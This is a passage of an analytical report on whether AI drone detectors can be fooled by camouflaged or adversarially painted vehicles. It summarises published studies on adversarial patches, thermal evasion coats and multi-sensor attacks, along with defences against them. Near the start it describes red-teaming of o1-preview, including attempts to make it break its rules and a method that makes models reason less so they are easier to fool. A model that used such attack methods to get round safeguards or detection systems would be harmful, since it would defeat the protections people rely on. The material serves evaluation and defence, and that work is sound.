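In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reasoning for longer makes models harder to fool, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They mostly attacked the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with text. When a task had a clear right answer, such as a sum, the attacks usually succeeded less often the longer the models reasoned, and in many cases the success rate fell close to zero.

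They also tested a version of o1 that accepts images on two sets of pictures. One contained natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The other contained pictures with faint computed changes that altered each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps. The model's accuracy generally rose with more reasoning on both sets, and also on the unaltered originals. This is encouraging, but the attackers had computed the changes against Bard, an older Google system, and nobody had adapted them to o1. The result therefore applies to attacks transferred from another model, not to an opponent who has o1 itself.

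The gains stalled in several cases. More reasoning didn't help much when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers found loopholes. When forty people tried to make o1-preview break its rules, they needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest of five compute settings and about 23 at the highest, but the three settings in between all took close to 16. The team also found a way to make models think less, which made them easier to fool. A strict time limit might have a similar effect without any attacker.

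Later studies narrowed the claim. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when an attacker had access to the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation improves robustness most in models that are already robust, and argues that it works better the more the attacked input resembles the training data. If that holds for camouflage, longer reasoning would help least in the case where a commander would most want it, a vehicle unlike anything in the training data.

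A search may also not have time for longer computation. In *CloudTrack* (2024), four vision-language models searched drone pictures for people who matched a description. The fastest took 0.9 seconds per picture and had an mAP of 25%, while the slowest took 7 seconds and reached 49%. Processing the 10,000 tiles one at a time would take about 2.4 hours with the fastest model and 19 hours with the slowest. Newer models may be faster and better, but a sensible design would probably still use a quick detector with a low threshold to pick out suspicious tiles and pass only those to the slow model. The slow model could then remove many false alarms, but it would never examine a tile in which the quick detector had found nothing.

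### More computation in training

Developers can also use more computation before the system is in use, by training larger models on more pictures. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as trucks, ships and horses. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report that the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in six years. They calculated that additional computation improves accuracy under attack less than it improves ordinary accuracy.

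In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes on up to 300 million computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results. Their best model classified 74% of pictures correctly under attack, while ordinary models classify almost all the unaltered pictures correctly. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed.

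People also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures in a small test. Bartoldson and colleagues explain that the attack sometimes alters a tiny picture so much that its original label no longer fits. This flaw in the benchmark accounts for part of the remaining gap, but not the part between 74% and 90%. They conclude that closing that part will take better methods as well as more computation.

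Scaling up adversarial training helped somewhat more on larger pictures. Zaremba and colleagues summarise AdvXL, a 2024 project that did this on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. Its best model had about a billion parameters and learned from about 5 billion examples. It correctly classified 84% of unaltered pictures and 71% of attacked ones, the latter more than 10 percentage points above earlier work. The attack could change each pixel by only 4 of 255 steps, half as much as in the CIFAR-10 tests.

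Scaling up models for other reasons also makes them harder to fool, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models on altered pictures, including ones with random noise, masks and changes of style. A tenfold increase in training data reduced the success of these alterations by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected pictures did better than others trained on far more, which is somewhat encouraging for an army with a modest collection of drone footage.

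All of these experiments used classifiers, and most allowed much smaller changes to each pixel than paint can make. The results suggest that bigger training runs will make camouflage harder to design but not useless. However, the results cannot be used to estimate the miss rate for painted vehicles.

### How a shorter decision time lets errors through

If faster processing saves two seconds, the users can use them for another check or act two seconds sooner. Acting sooner may be the main benefit when a target is about to disappear, but the users lose whatever they might have learned in those two seconds. A truck might have driven out of a shadow, or a drone might have reached an angle that showed a supposed vehicle to be a signpost and a bicycle.

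People also make more mistakes when they hurry. Bartoldson and colleagues cite research in which pictures computed to fool ordinary networks also fooled people, but only when they had little time to look. A reviewer who has half a second for each box may therefore repeat some of the detector's errors instead of catching them.

Faster searching also produces more false alarms for the operator to check. Suppose a system covers the 10,000 tiles in an hour and raises 100 false alarms. At ten seconds each, the operator needs about 17 minutes to check them. If a faster system covers four times the area in the same hour, it raises 400 false alarms, which take about 67 minutes to check. The operator must then hurry, skip some or raise the threshold, and each leads to more errors.

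Raising the frame rate can weaken safeguards that count frames. The method in *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* suppresses false alarms by discarding any object that appears in fewer than five consecutive frames. At 10 frames a second, a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 12 metres between the first and fifth frames, far enough for some false resemblances to disappear. At 100 frames a second it travels only 1.2 metres, and a bush that resembled a truck in the first frame will very likely still resemble one in the fifth. Developers who speed up a system should therefore state such rules in seconds or degrees of viewing angle, and test them again at the new frame rate.

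## Retraining and software defences

A detector, however fast, will miss a painted truck if its training did not prepare it for the paint. Developers can change the training or add software that finds and removes misleading patterns from the image before the detector runs. In published tests, the best methods recover more than half of the accuracy lost to a computed pattern. Many others fail when the attacker designs the pattern to defeat them.

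None of these tests used military vehicles. Most used pictures of people in patterned clothing, which is the closest equivalent to a painted truck, and two studies used overhead pictures of civilian scenes. A buyer can use the percentages to help choose between methods, but not to predict how many trucks a drone would miss.

### Retraining on new paint

Todd Humphreys estimates that retraining a detector on striped trucks takes thousands of pictures, as Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* for RFE/RL. If 3,000 are enough and drones bring back one usable picture each of 40 striped trucks a day, collecting them takes 75 days, which is most of the 12 weeks between repaintings in the earlier example. Drawing a box around each truck takes only 25 hours, at half a minute a box.

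The computing is also quick. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on about 118,000 everyday photographs in 44 hours on eight graphics cards, using a more demanding method than ordinary retraining. If an army needs six months to retrain, as Schuyler Moore complained, it probably spends most of that time collecting pictures, testing the new version and getting it onto the drones.

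Developers can save time by making the training images themselves. Training on the computer-generated camouflage described earlier recovered 13 of the 30 points of accuracy lost to nets and branches. A developer could add hundreds of paint schemes to existing photographs in the same way, before any of those schemes appears on a road.

This helps against repainting only if learning many patterns prepares a model for one it has never seen. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, provide some evidence that it sometimes does. They retrained three programs that find and remove adversarial patches before detection, using many kinds of patch, and included two new ones in the test. Retraining a program called SAC raised the detector's average precision for people with the new patches from 4% to 71% and from 34% to 64%. Retraining another,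 Adyolo, raised it from 8% to 38% on one patch but only from 18% to 22% on the other.

Training on arbitrary patterns gives much less protection against computed ones. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, retrained YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars with simulated weather and patches of random pixels on the roofs. The retrained detector's average confidence was 0.96 for cars without a patch, 0.52 for cars with a patch computed against the original detector, and 0.25 for cars with a patch computed against the retrained one. An opponent who recovers a drone with the new software can therefore compute a new pattern. Opponents without the software can still try different stripes.

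### Adversarial training

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. At each step, the program computes a change to the picture that raises the detector's error as much as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the changed picture. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over all pictures of [ max over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is a picture, y its correct boxes, δ the change and L the loss. The choice of allowed changes matters a great deal, because a detector may gain little resistance to kinds of attack that were not part of its training.

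PBCAT, the method of Li and colleagues, changes the training pictures in two ways. First, it adds a square patch to half of the objects, at a random position near the middle of each object's bounding box. If the position were fixed, a detector could learn to use the patch as a marker for where the box should go. For a square box, the patch covers 16% of the area. The program divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 that affect the error most. Second, it adds a faint pattern to the whole picture that changes no pixel by more than 4 of 255 brightness steps.

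Li and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector on people in simulated attacks. The attacker had full access to the trained detector and computed either a patch or a pattern covering all of a person's clothing. The figures are AP50 scores.

| Training | No attack | Patch | Repeating pattern on all clothing | Camouflage-like pattern on all clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
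| Faint changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Patches only | not given | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against patterned clothing, which suggests that it wouldn't help much with a fully painted truck either. Adding faint changes to the whole picture made a large difference, but enlarging the patches didn't help. In one version of PBCAT, doubling their width cut the average precision against the repeating pattern from 51% to 25%, perhaps because such large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

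This detector lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on unaltered pictures, but other designs may lose more. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO models because the method starts from a network that has already had adversarial training, and none was available for YOLO. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, later replaced YOLOv8's core network with a more suitable one and trained the resulting model on faint changes. This model's AP for people in unaltered pictures was 66%, compared with 96% for Faster R-CNN.

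The protection also varies between detector designs. After PBCAT training, the transformer-based DN-DETR had an AP of 57% against the camouflage-like pattern but only 17% against the repeating one. FCOS, a simpler convolutional detector, had an AP of 26% against the first pattern and 55% against the second. A supplier that uses adversarial training should therefore show results for the detector it sells.

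Li and colleagues also ran PBCAT on four videos of people in real printed clothing. It detected the people in most frames, but the paper gives no percentages.

### Training with a few hundred pictures

An army training a detector for one stretch of road may have hundreds of labelled pictures instead of 118,000. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training on such a small set and found that it was unstable and gave bad results in every setting. Their method, ARMOR, replaces the computed patches with random ones and blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so the detector has to learn from the cars themselves.

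The training has three phases. The first uses ordinary pictures, and the second uses blacked-out ones. After the second phase, the detector tends to treat anything that isn't black as a car, and its AP on ordinary pictures drops to 64%. The third phase mixes the ordinary pictures back in and restores the AP to 100%.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used 843 pictures from the side street where Du and colleagues had filmed their printed patches. They trained the detector on the first 780 and tested it on the last 63, so both sets showed the same street from the same camera. The figures are average confidence scores for the cars.

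| Training | No patch | Patch computed against the original detector | The same kind of patch, printed | Patch computed against the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

In the last column, the ordinary detector still had an AP of 95%, but its confidence scores were so low that it would miss nearly every car at a threshold of 0.5. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack on ARMOR, ARMOR's average confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. An attacker using the strongest version could probably hide roughly half the cars at the 0.5 threshold.

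ARMOR did badly on moving cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues simulated fast driving with three palm-sized pull-back toy cars. Without a patch, ARMOR's average confidence in the blurred cars was 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary retraining. With a printed patch, ARMOR's average was 0.59, compared with 0.23 after ordinary retraining.

Wang and colleagues note that 0.65 is still above the usual threshold of 0.5, but it is an average, and the scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.27. If the scores followed a bell curve, ARMOR would miss about 29% of the blurred cars without a patch, while the ordinary detector would miss almost none. ARMOR would miss about 40% of the cars with a patch, and the ordinary detector about 77%. On these rough figures, ARMOR would miss fewer cars overall only if more than about 44% of them had patches.

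A likely reason is that ARMOR relies more on the car's details, which look different when blurred, and that its training pictures contained no blurred cars. Adding some might fix the problem, but the study didn't test this. It also covered only patches on or around a car, so it is unclear whether ARMOR would help against a vehicle painted all over.

### Finding the pattern

A pattern that hides a truck from one detector may be easy for another to detect. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten published patches into satellite pictures and trained a detector to find the patches themselves. On 1,029 test pictures, that detector reached an F1 score of 0.999, which means almost no misses or false alarms.

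That test used the same ten patches for training and testing, so Van Etten tried a harder one. He computed 24 patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures, and trained a patch detector on ten of them. The vehicle detector's average F1 score was 0.55 without patches and 0.38 with them, while the patch detector averaged 0.68. An operator could run both detectors and treat a detected patch as a sign that something is hidden.

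The patch detector averaged an F1 score of 0.73 on 12 of the 14 unfamiliar patches, close to its average of 0.75 on the patches it had trained on. On the other two, which were black and white, it scored only 0.13 and 0.12. One of these was the most effective patch at hiding vehicles. Van Etten attributes the failure to how different the two looked from the training patches. A patch detector, like a vehicle detector, can therefore fail on inputs unlike its training data.

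Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find, so an opponent has to compromise. However, Van Etten's attacker did not know about the patch detector, and most of the simulated patches were partly transparent, which paint usually isn't. Van Etten also didn't test patterns that covered whole vehicles.

### Blurring patterns with strong contrast

Zhang and colleagues look for suspicious contrast instead of familiar patches. Their method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), uses a wavelet transform, which measures how much brightness varies at different scales. At the finest scale, it divides a grey version of the picture into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If the top row of a block has brightness a and b and the bottom row c and d, the program computes

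- difference between left and right: (b + d − a − c)/2
- difference between top and bottom: (c + d − a − b)/2
- difference between the diagonals: (a + d − b − c)/2

The program squares the three numbers, adds them and takes the square root. It then averages the result over neighbouring blocks and marks the area as suspicious if the average exceeds 0.17, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Narrow stripes with brightness 0.4 and 0.6, aligned with the blocks, give 0.2, so the program marks them. Stripes of 0.45 and 0.55 give 0.1, so it doesn't.

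The program repeats this at coarser scales, up to blocks of 8 pixels, and blurs the marked areas. It runs the detector on the original picture and on three versions with different amounts of blurring, then merges the boxes. Several versions are necessary because coarse blurring can erase a small object. A distant truck might be only one or two blocks long, so a tester should check what the filter does to vehicles of that size. Sunlit leaves also have strong contrast, so the tester should check them separately.

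Zhang and colleagues combined the filter with a detector trained on faint changes. They measured its AP50 for people in simulated attacks by an attacker who knew the defence.

| Defence | Patch | Patch on a shirt | Repeating pattern on all clothing | Camouflage-like pattern on all clothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 11.6% |
| ASD filter only | 58.8% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 34.9% |
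| Adversarial training only | 55.5% | 9.6% | 29.1% | 39.6% | 33.4% |
| Both | 88.0% | 62.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% | 68.7% |

The filter and adversarial training work much better together than alone. An attacker can evade the filter with weak-contrast patterns, which adversarial training is meant to cover. The best earlier defence, combined with the same adversarial training, averaged 47%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that any pattern weak enough to pass the filter must change the pixels only slightly, but they prove only the converse, that small changes to the pixels always produce weak contrast. Repainting a dark door in one pale colour is a large change, but the filter measures only the edges. Smooth changes of colour therefore remain an obvious option for an attacker. The camouflage-like pattern, limited to a fixed set of four camouflage colours, was the most successful of the four attacks.

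PBCAT's results are similar, with AP about 10 points lower against both the patch and the repeating pattern, and slightly higher against the camouflage-like pattern. The two papers report nearly the same scores for the detector trained only on faint changes, so the comparison is probably fair. They share several authors, so independent tests of both methods would be valuable.

The filter's main drawback is that it slows processing from 22.5 milliseconds a picture to 56.8, or from about 44 pictures a second to 18. A version that runs the detector only once took 23.3 milliseconds but reached an AP of 79% against the patch, compared with 88% for the full version. The full filter also lowered the stricter AP on unaltered everyday photographs from 37.4% to 34.9%.

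### Eleven defences in one comparison

Developers usually test their defences against different attacks, so the percentages they report are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues ran 11 defences under the same conditions. They computed 94 patches with 13 methods, pasted them onto people in photographs and measured the AP50 of 11 detectors. The attackers knew the detectors but not the defences. The table includes the three best defences and three others.

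| Defence | What it looks for | Average AP | Lowest AP | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | | |
| NutNet | areas unlike ordinary pictures | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | areas that differ from their surroundings | 76.1% | 41.0% | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | patches, with a trained detector | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.5 s |
| LGS | sharp changes between nearby pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.8 s |
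| SAC | outlines of patches, with a trained model | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | areas with very irregular detail | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 s |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard performed nearly equally on average, but NutNet had the best worst-case result and was hundreds of times faster than PAD. PAD would take more than three days to process the 10,000 tiles in the earlier search.

NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. A defence can spoil a patch's effect without outlining it perfectly, and removing a patch is of little use if part of the person disappears with it. Buyers should therefore give more weight to how many objects the detector finds after the defence has run than to the share of patches found.

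Zheng and colleagues report that most defences work poorly against patches that look natural, such as a picture of a dog. NutNet, for example, raised the detectors' average precision (AP) by only 7 and 10 points for two such patches, compared with 31 to 38 points for three more artificial ones. But there was less to recover with the natural-looking patches, because even without a defence the detectors had an AP of 73% and 71% for people wearing them.

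They also printed 30 patches and took 540 pictures with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from many angles. Defences that had done well in simulation generally did well here too, but several others overtook PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches and remove them. PAD could do the same to a striped truck, because the truck's whole surface differs from its surroundings.

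The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, where average precision was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. Each patch had only 18 pictures, spread over many conditions, so the results for any one condition are uncertain. The distances were also far too short to draw many conclusions about drones.

### Guarantees against patches

The only evidence for most defences is that they have withstood the attacks tried against them. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits, whatever its pattern, can hide a particular object. The proof holds for such patches even if the attacker knows how the defence works.

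ObjectSeeker, one of the two certified methods in the comparison, draws lines across the picture and blanks out one side at a time. If a line separates the patch from enough of the truck, at least one of the blanked pictures shows part of the truck and none of the patch. If the detector finds the truck from that part, the attacker can't prevent that detection. The system doesn't need to know where the patch is, because the proof covers every possible position.

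The guarantee depends on the size of the patch relative to the object. Suppose the guarantee covers any square patch up to 1% of a picture 416 pixels wide, or about 42 by 42 pixels. If the patch sits in the middle of a truck 60 pixels long, only about 9 pixels show at each end. A blanked picture without the patch can show only one end of the truck, so the detector would have to recognise the truck from at most 9 pixels of its length. A patch of that size can completely cover a truck 40 pixels long, leaving nothing to detect, so there is no guarantee. For the same reason, this approach can't certify anything about a truck painted all over.

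Certified methods also take longer. Blanking both sides of 30 lines in each direction, one side at a time, gives the detector 120 extra pictures to process. At 22.5 milliseconds each, they take 2.7 seconds unless the hardware can process several at once. Zheng and colleagues report that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. Another approach, randomised smoothing, combines the results for many noisy copies of a picture. Wang and colleagues call it impractical because it needs thousands of runs per frame.

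In the comparison, the certified methods were less accurate than the best uncertified ones. With one patch per scene, YOLOv3's AP was 32% without a defence, 69% with the certified ObjectSeeker and 87% with the uncertified NutNet. The 69% was measured against one attack. The share of objects that the proof covers is a separate figure, and it can't be higher than the share found under any permitted attack. A supplier of a certified system should give the share covered by the proof for vehicles of realistic size, along with the patch size, the number of patches and the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

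### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed against the whole system, including the defence, and can completely change how defences rank. This table gives AP50 for detecting people with Faster R-CNN. The first column of figures comes from Zheng and colleagues and the others from Li and colleagues, so the patches differ between the two sources.

| Defence | Patches, attacker unaware of the defence | Patch, attacker aware | Repeating pattern on all clothing, attacker aware |
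|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 37% | 0.2% |
| NAPGuard | 86% | 47% | 2.2% |
| LGS | 81% | 24% | 3.9% |
| Jedi | 68% | 64% | 2.3% |
| SAC | 66% | 57% | 0.3% |

LGS was worse than no defence against the informed attacker's patch. None of the four defences gave useful protection against patterned clothing, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them against painted vehicles.

One reason for such failures is that a defence can block the attacker's calculation without making the detector any more reliable. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to one decimal place. Raising a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 then changes nothing, so an attack program that tries small steps finds none that helps. The attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding only when working out which way to change the pattern. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned that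 such "obfuscated gradients" give a false sense of security. Zhang and colleagues used this trick against several earlier defences, including Jedi and SAC.

Attackers can design patches to evade defences that look for one telltale property. LGS looks for sharp changes between pixels, so an attacker can penalise sharp changes when computing the patch, which produces a smoother pattern. NAPGuard is itself a neural network, so an attacker can compute a patch that fools both it and the object detector.

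Zheng and colleagues found that PAD stayed fairly robust under adaptive attack and that DIFFender was more robust than NutNet. They attribute this to PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness, which make the attacker's calculations difficult. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker may need only a better calculation. Their case for Jedi and a similar method, Zmask, is stronger, because both detect properties that a patch seems to need in order to work. But Jedi failed against patterned clothing in tests by Li and colleagues, so the argument may hold only for patches.

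Adversarial training has held up better because it changes the detector without disrupting the attacker's calculation. Zhang and colleagues tested three adaptive patch attacks on ASD. One computed the patch through the filter and the detector together, one penalised strong contrast, and one kept all brightness values within a range of 0.17 so that the filter would never react. The last attack cut the AP to 59% when the filter was used alone, but none of the three brought it below 88% when adversarial training was added.

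How well adversarial training works depends on what the opponent can obtain. Zhang and colleagues also tested videos of people in real clothing with two patterns computed against an undefended detector. The undefended detector's average precision (AP) was 0.2% for one pattern and 6% for the other. Adversarial training alone raised AP to 99% and 100%, compared with 29% and 40% in simulations where the attacker knew the defence. The videos showed only a few people in two settings, but they suggest that adversarial training could work very well against an opponent who has never had access to the system.

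An attacker who knows the training method but lacks the exact model has some of the advantage. When Li and colleagues computed patches against one PBCAT-trained detector and used them on another, the AP was 60 to 83%, compared with 56 to 78% when they attacked each detector directly.

Drones crash and opponents recover them, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the software will stay secret. In a sensible test, an independent team gets the complete system, including the defence, and a fixed amount of time to compute patterns that cover a whole vehicle. The team should then report the miss rate at the working threshold for those patterns and for others made without access to the system. The difference shows how many more vehicles the system would miss once an opponent has captured a drone.

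## Adding other sensors and human observers

Even with retraining and filters, the detector still relies on visible-light images, and an opponent controls much of how a truck looks in them. A thermal camera, a radar or a hyperspectral camera measures properties that ordinary paint may not change. A person may also notice a striped truck that the detector missed. Adding a sensor or a human observer can cut the miss rate sharply, but only if the new sensor or observer doesn't miss the same vehicles as the detector.

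### What the other sensors measure

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it works in the dark. The amount depends on an object's temperature and on its emissivity ε, the share it emits of the maximum possible at that temperature. The surface also reflects a share 1 − ε of the radiation from its surroundings. Its apparent temperature Tₐ is therefore roughly

Tₐ⁴ = εT⁴ + (1 − ε)Tₛ⁴

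where T is the temperature of the surface and Tₛ that of the surroundings, both in kelvins. Most ordinary paints have an emissivity of about 0.9, whatever their colour. A bonnet at 60 °C in surroundings at 15 °C appears to be at about 56 °C in either white or green paint, so stripes largely disappear from the thermal picture. They can reappear in strong sunlight, which heats dark paint more than white. Bare metal emits much less, and at an emissivity of 0.1 the same bonnet would appear to be at only 20 °C.

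In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues say their thermal detector missed a metal tank mainly because metals have low emissivity, about 0.05 to 0.3. An attacker can exploit the same effect with metal film, but *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that a printed visible-light pattern won't necessarily work in infrared.

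Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance from the delay of their echoes. Metal panels and corners usually return strong echoes. The waves are typically centimetres long, so a coat of ordinary paint a fraction of a millimetre thick barely affects them. Absorbing materials can weaken the echo, but a radar's maximum range against an object varies only with the fourth root of the echo's strength. A cover that removes 90% of the echo still leaves 56% of that range, if nothing else limits detection.

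A hyperspectral camera measures reflected light in many narrow bands, often hundreds, while an ordinary camera measures three. Green paint may match leaves in the visible bands but reflect much less near-infrared light. For example, leaves might reflect 10% of green light, 5% of red and 50% of near-infrared, while a paint reflects 10%, 5% and 10%. A program can treat each set of numbers as an arrow and calculate the angle between them. The angle is zero in the visible bands alone, but about 36 degrees when near-infrared is included. A shadow that halves all three values leaves the angle unchanged.

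Unlike the other two sensors, a hyperspectral sensor responds to paint, so paint that matches leaves in every measured band can still hide a truck. Distance also limits detection, because several hyperspectral satellites have pixels about 30 metres wide, and a truck of 20 square metres fills only about 2% of one. *Evaluation of military camouflage using hyperspectral satellite data* (2025), a conference talk in Madrid, covered this use of satellites, but its public listing gives no results.

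### Hiding people from thermal cameras

An opponent can also use a computer to design heat patterns against thermal detectors. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, fixed 36 squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, inside a coat that looked ordinary from outside. Each square was 6 centimetres wide and blocked body heat, so it appeared black in the thermal image. A program chose the squares' positions and angles on a three-dimensional model of a person to lower the scores of the detector YOLOv9.

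The team then filmed volunteers turning on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from the camera. The table shows the share of people the detector missed.

| Clothing | Simulation | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.7% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Squares in random positions | 38.2% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Squares in computed positions | 86.4% | 80.1% | 76.9% |

The random squares hid some people through insulation alone, but most of the effect came from the computed arrangement. In simulation, 60 squares worked slightly less well than 36. In the team's earlier research, fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect, probably because a completely dark figure still has the outline of a person.

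The coat worked almost as well in physical tests as in digital ones, but the distances were short, and the success rate dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. The pattern also faded above about 30 °C, when the squares were nearly as warm as the body, and crossing the arms cut the success rate from 81% to 61%. The coat did less well against detectors that the program had not used. In the physical tests, YOLOv8 missed 50% of people and DINO missed 19%. A second coat, computed against three detectors at once, raised these figures to 68% and 57%.

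Adversarial training helped only a little, reducing the attack's success rate in simulation from 86% to 75%. These results are a good reason not to treat a thermal camera as secure, but they don't show that a truck could hide in the same way. An engine produces far more heat than a person, and a drone would usually be much further away.

### Materials for several bands at once

Armies already use multi-spectral camouflage nets. A European project called ACROSS is trying to go further, with materials that adapt to their surroundings. In *ACROSS*, an undated interview published by TNO, two researchers at the Dutch institute describe a system that would measure the background in visible light, infrared and radar, then change an object's appearance to match in all three.

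One approach uses metasurfaces, thin sheets covered with structures smaller than the wavelength they are meant to control. The shape and arrangement of these structures determine how the sheet reflects or scatters a wave. In principle, the sheet could weaken a truck's radar echo or change the truck's apparent colour or temperature.

So far these are aims. The project runs from December 2023 to May 2027 with about €14.6 million from the EU. TNO describes demonstration suits and vehicles as still in development and gives no measured reduction in detection. The researchers still have to find out whether a suit is too heavy, overheats its wearer or needs batteries that soldiers can't use in the field. They are working with flat or slightly curved surfaces because more complex shapes are hard to model.

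Movement is another difficulty, because the material has to respond as the background changes. The researchers consider this feasible at low speed but harder at higher speeds. Two drones in different places also see the same truck against different backgrounds, so a surface that matches one may not match the other. A buyer should test existing multi-band nets now, and adaptive materials once there are working samples.

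### The arithmetic of two cameras

YOLOv5 missed 17% of the wrapped Peugeots in daylight. Suppose a thermal camera with its own detector misses 10% of the same vehicles, and the two detectors' misses are independent. If the system reports a vehicle when either detector finds it, it misses only the vehicles both miss, which is 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7%. If it requires both detectors to find the vehicle, it reports 0.83 × 0.90 = 74.7% and misses about 25%.

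False alarms change in the opposite direction. The last column shows them for the earlier search of 10,000 nearly empty tiles, assuming each detector raises a false alarm in 1% of tiles and that false alarms are also independent between detectors.

| Rule | Vehicles missed | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Visible camera alone | 17% | 100 |
| Thermal camera alone | 10% | 100 |
| Report if either fires | 1.7% | 199 |
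| Report only if both fire | 25.3% | 1 |

Reporting a target when either sensor detects one can cut misses to a tenth while doubling false reports, but this assumes the sensors' errors are independent. An opponent can remove that independence with a net or shelter that blocks both bands.

Suppose 8% of the vehicles stand under such cover and both cameras miss all of them. Tests of each camera alone could still give overall miss rates of 17% and 10%, if the cameras missed 9.8% and 2.2% of the uncovered vehicles. The either-fires rule would then miss

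0.08 + 0.92 × 0.098 × 0.022 = 8.2%

or nearly five times as many vehicles as the simple multiplication suggests. If the opponent responds by putting half of the vehicles under cover, the system misses just over 50%.

A thermal camera and a visible-light camera can miss the same vehicle even when nobody is trying to fool them. Around dawn and dusk, a parked truck may be nearly the same temperature as the ground, just when the visible-light camera is short of light. A supplier therefore shouldn't estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying two rates measured separately. It should point both cameras at the same vehicles and count those that neither detects. The cameras can also raise the same false alarm, since a sun-warmed wreck may resemble a working truck in both images.

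### Combined sensors in practice

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested three cameras together on a drone. One was thermal, one recorded 25 bands of red and near-infrared light, and one measured polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate. Polarisation can reveal smooth man-made surfaces. The targets were camouflaged tanks and missile vehicles, in metal and plastic versions, and a jeep. They appeared small in the polarisation image, equivalent to squares of about 26 to 39 pixels a side.

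Their system accepts a detection when at least two cameras agree, or when a single camera's score exceeds 0.75.

| System | Vehicles missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation camera | 38.4% | 91.7% |
| Multispectral camera | 41.4% | 92.3% |
| Thermal camera | 47.8% | 87.3% |
| All three, by vote | 29.6% | 89.9% |
| All three, by the network DEYOLO | 51.3% | 96.9% |

The vote found more vehicles than any single camera, with little loss of precision, but still missed three in ten. Accepting every detection from any camera would have missed 7.6% if the misses were independent, and more if the cameras tended to miss the same vehicles. A search that can tolerate false alarms might do better with this looser rule.

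DEYOLO, which combines the cameras' learned features inside one network, missed more vehicles than any single camera. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute this largely to poor alignment between the pictures. Alignment matters even for a vote, because the system has to recognise that two boxes mark the same object. If a box 26 pixels wide is shifted 10 pixels both horizontally and vertically, its IoU with the correct box is only 0.23. The voting system therefore enlarges small boxes before comparing them.

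An attacker can target the alignment between sensors. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) presents an attack that puts a camouflaged patch on the object and shifts its apparent position in the infrared image, so that the two sensors' signals no longer match. Requiring sensors to agree reduces false alarms, but it also gives an opponent this extra way to cause a missed detection.

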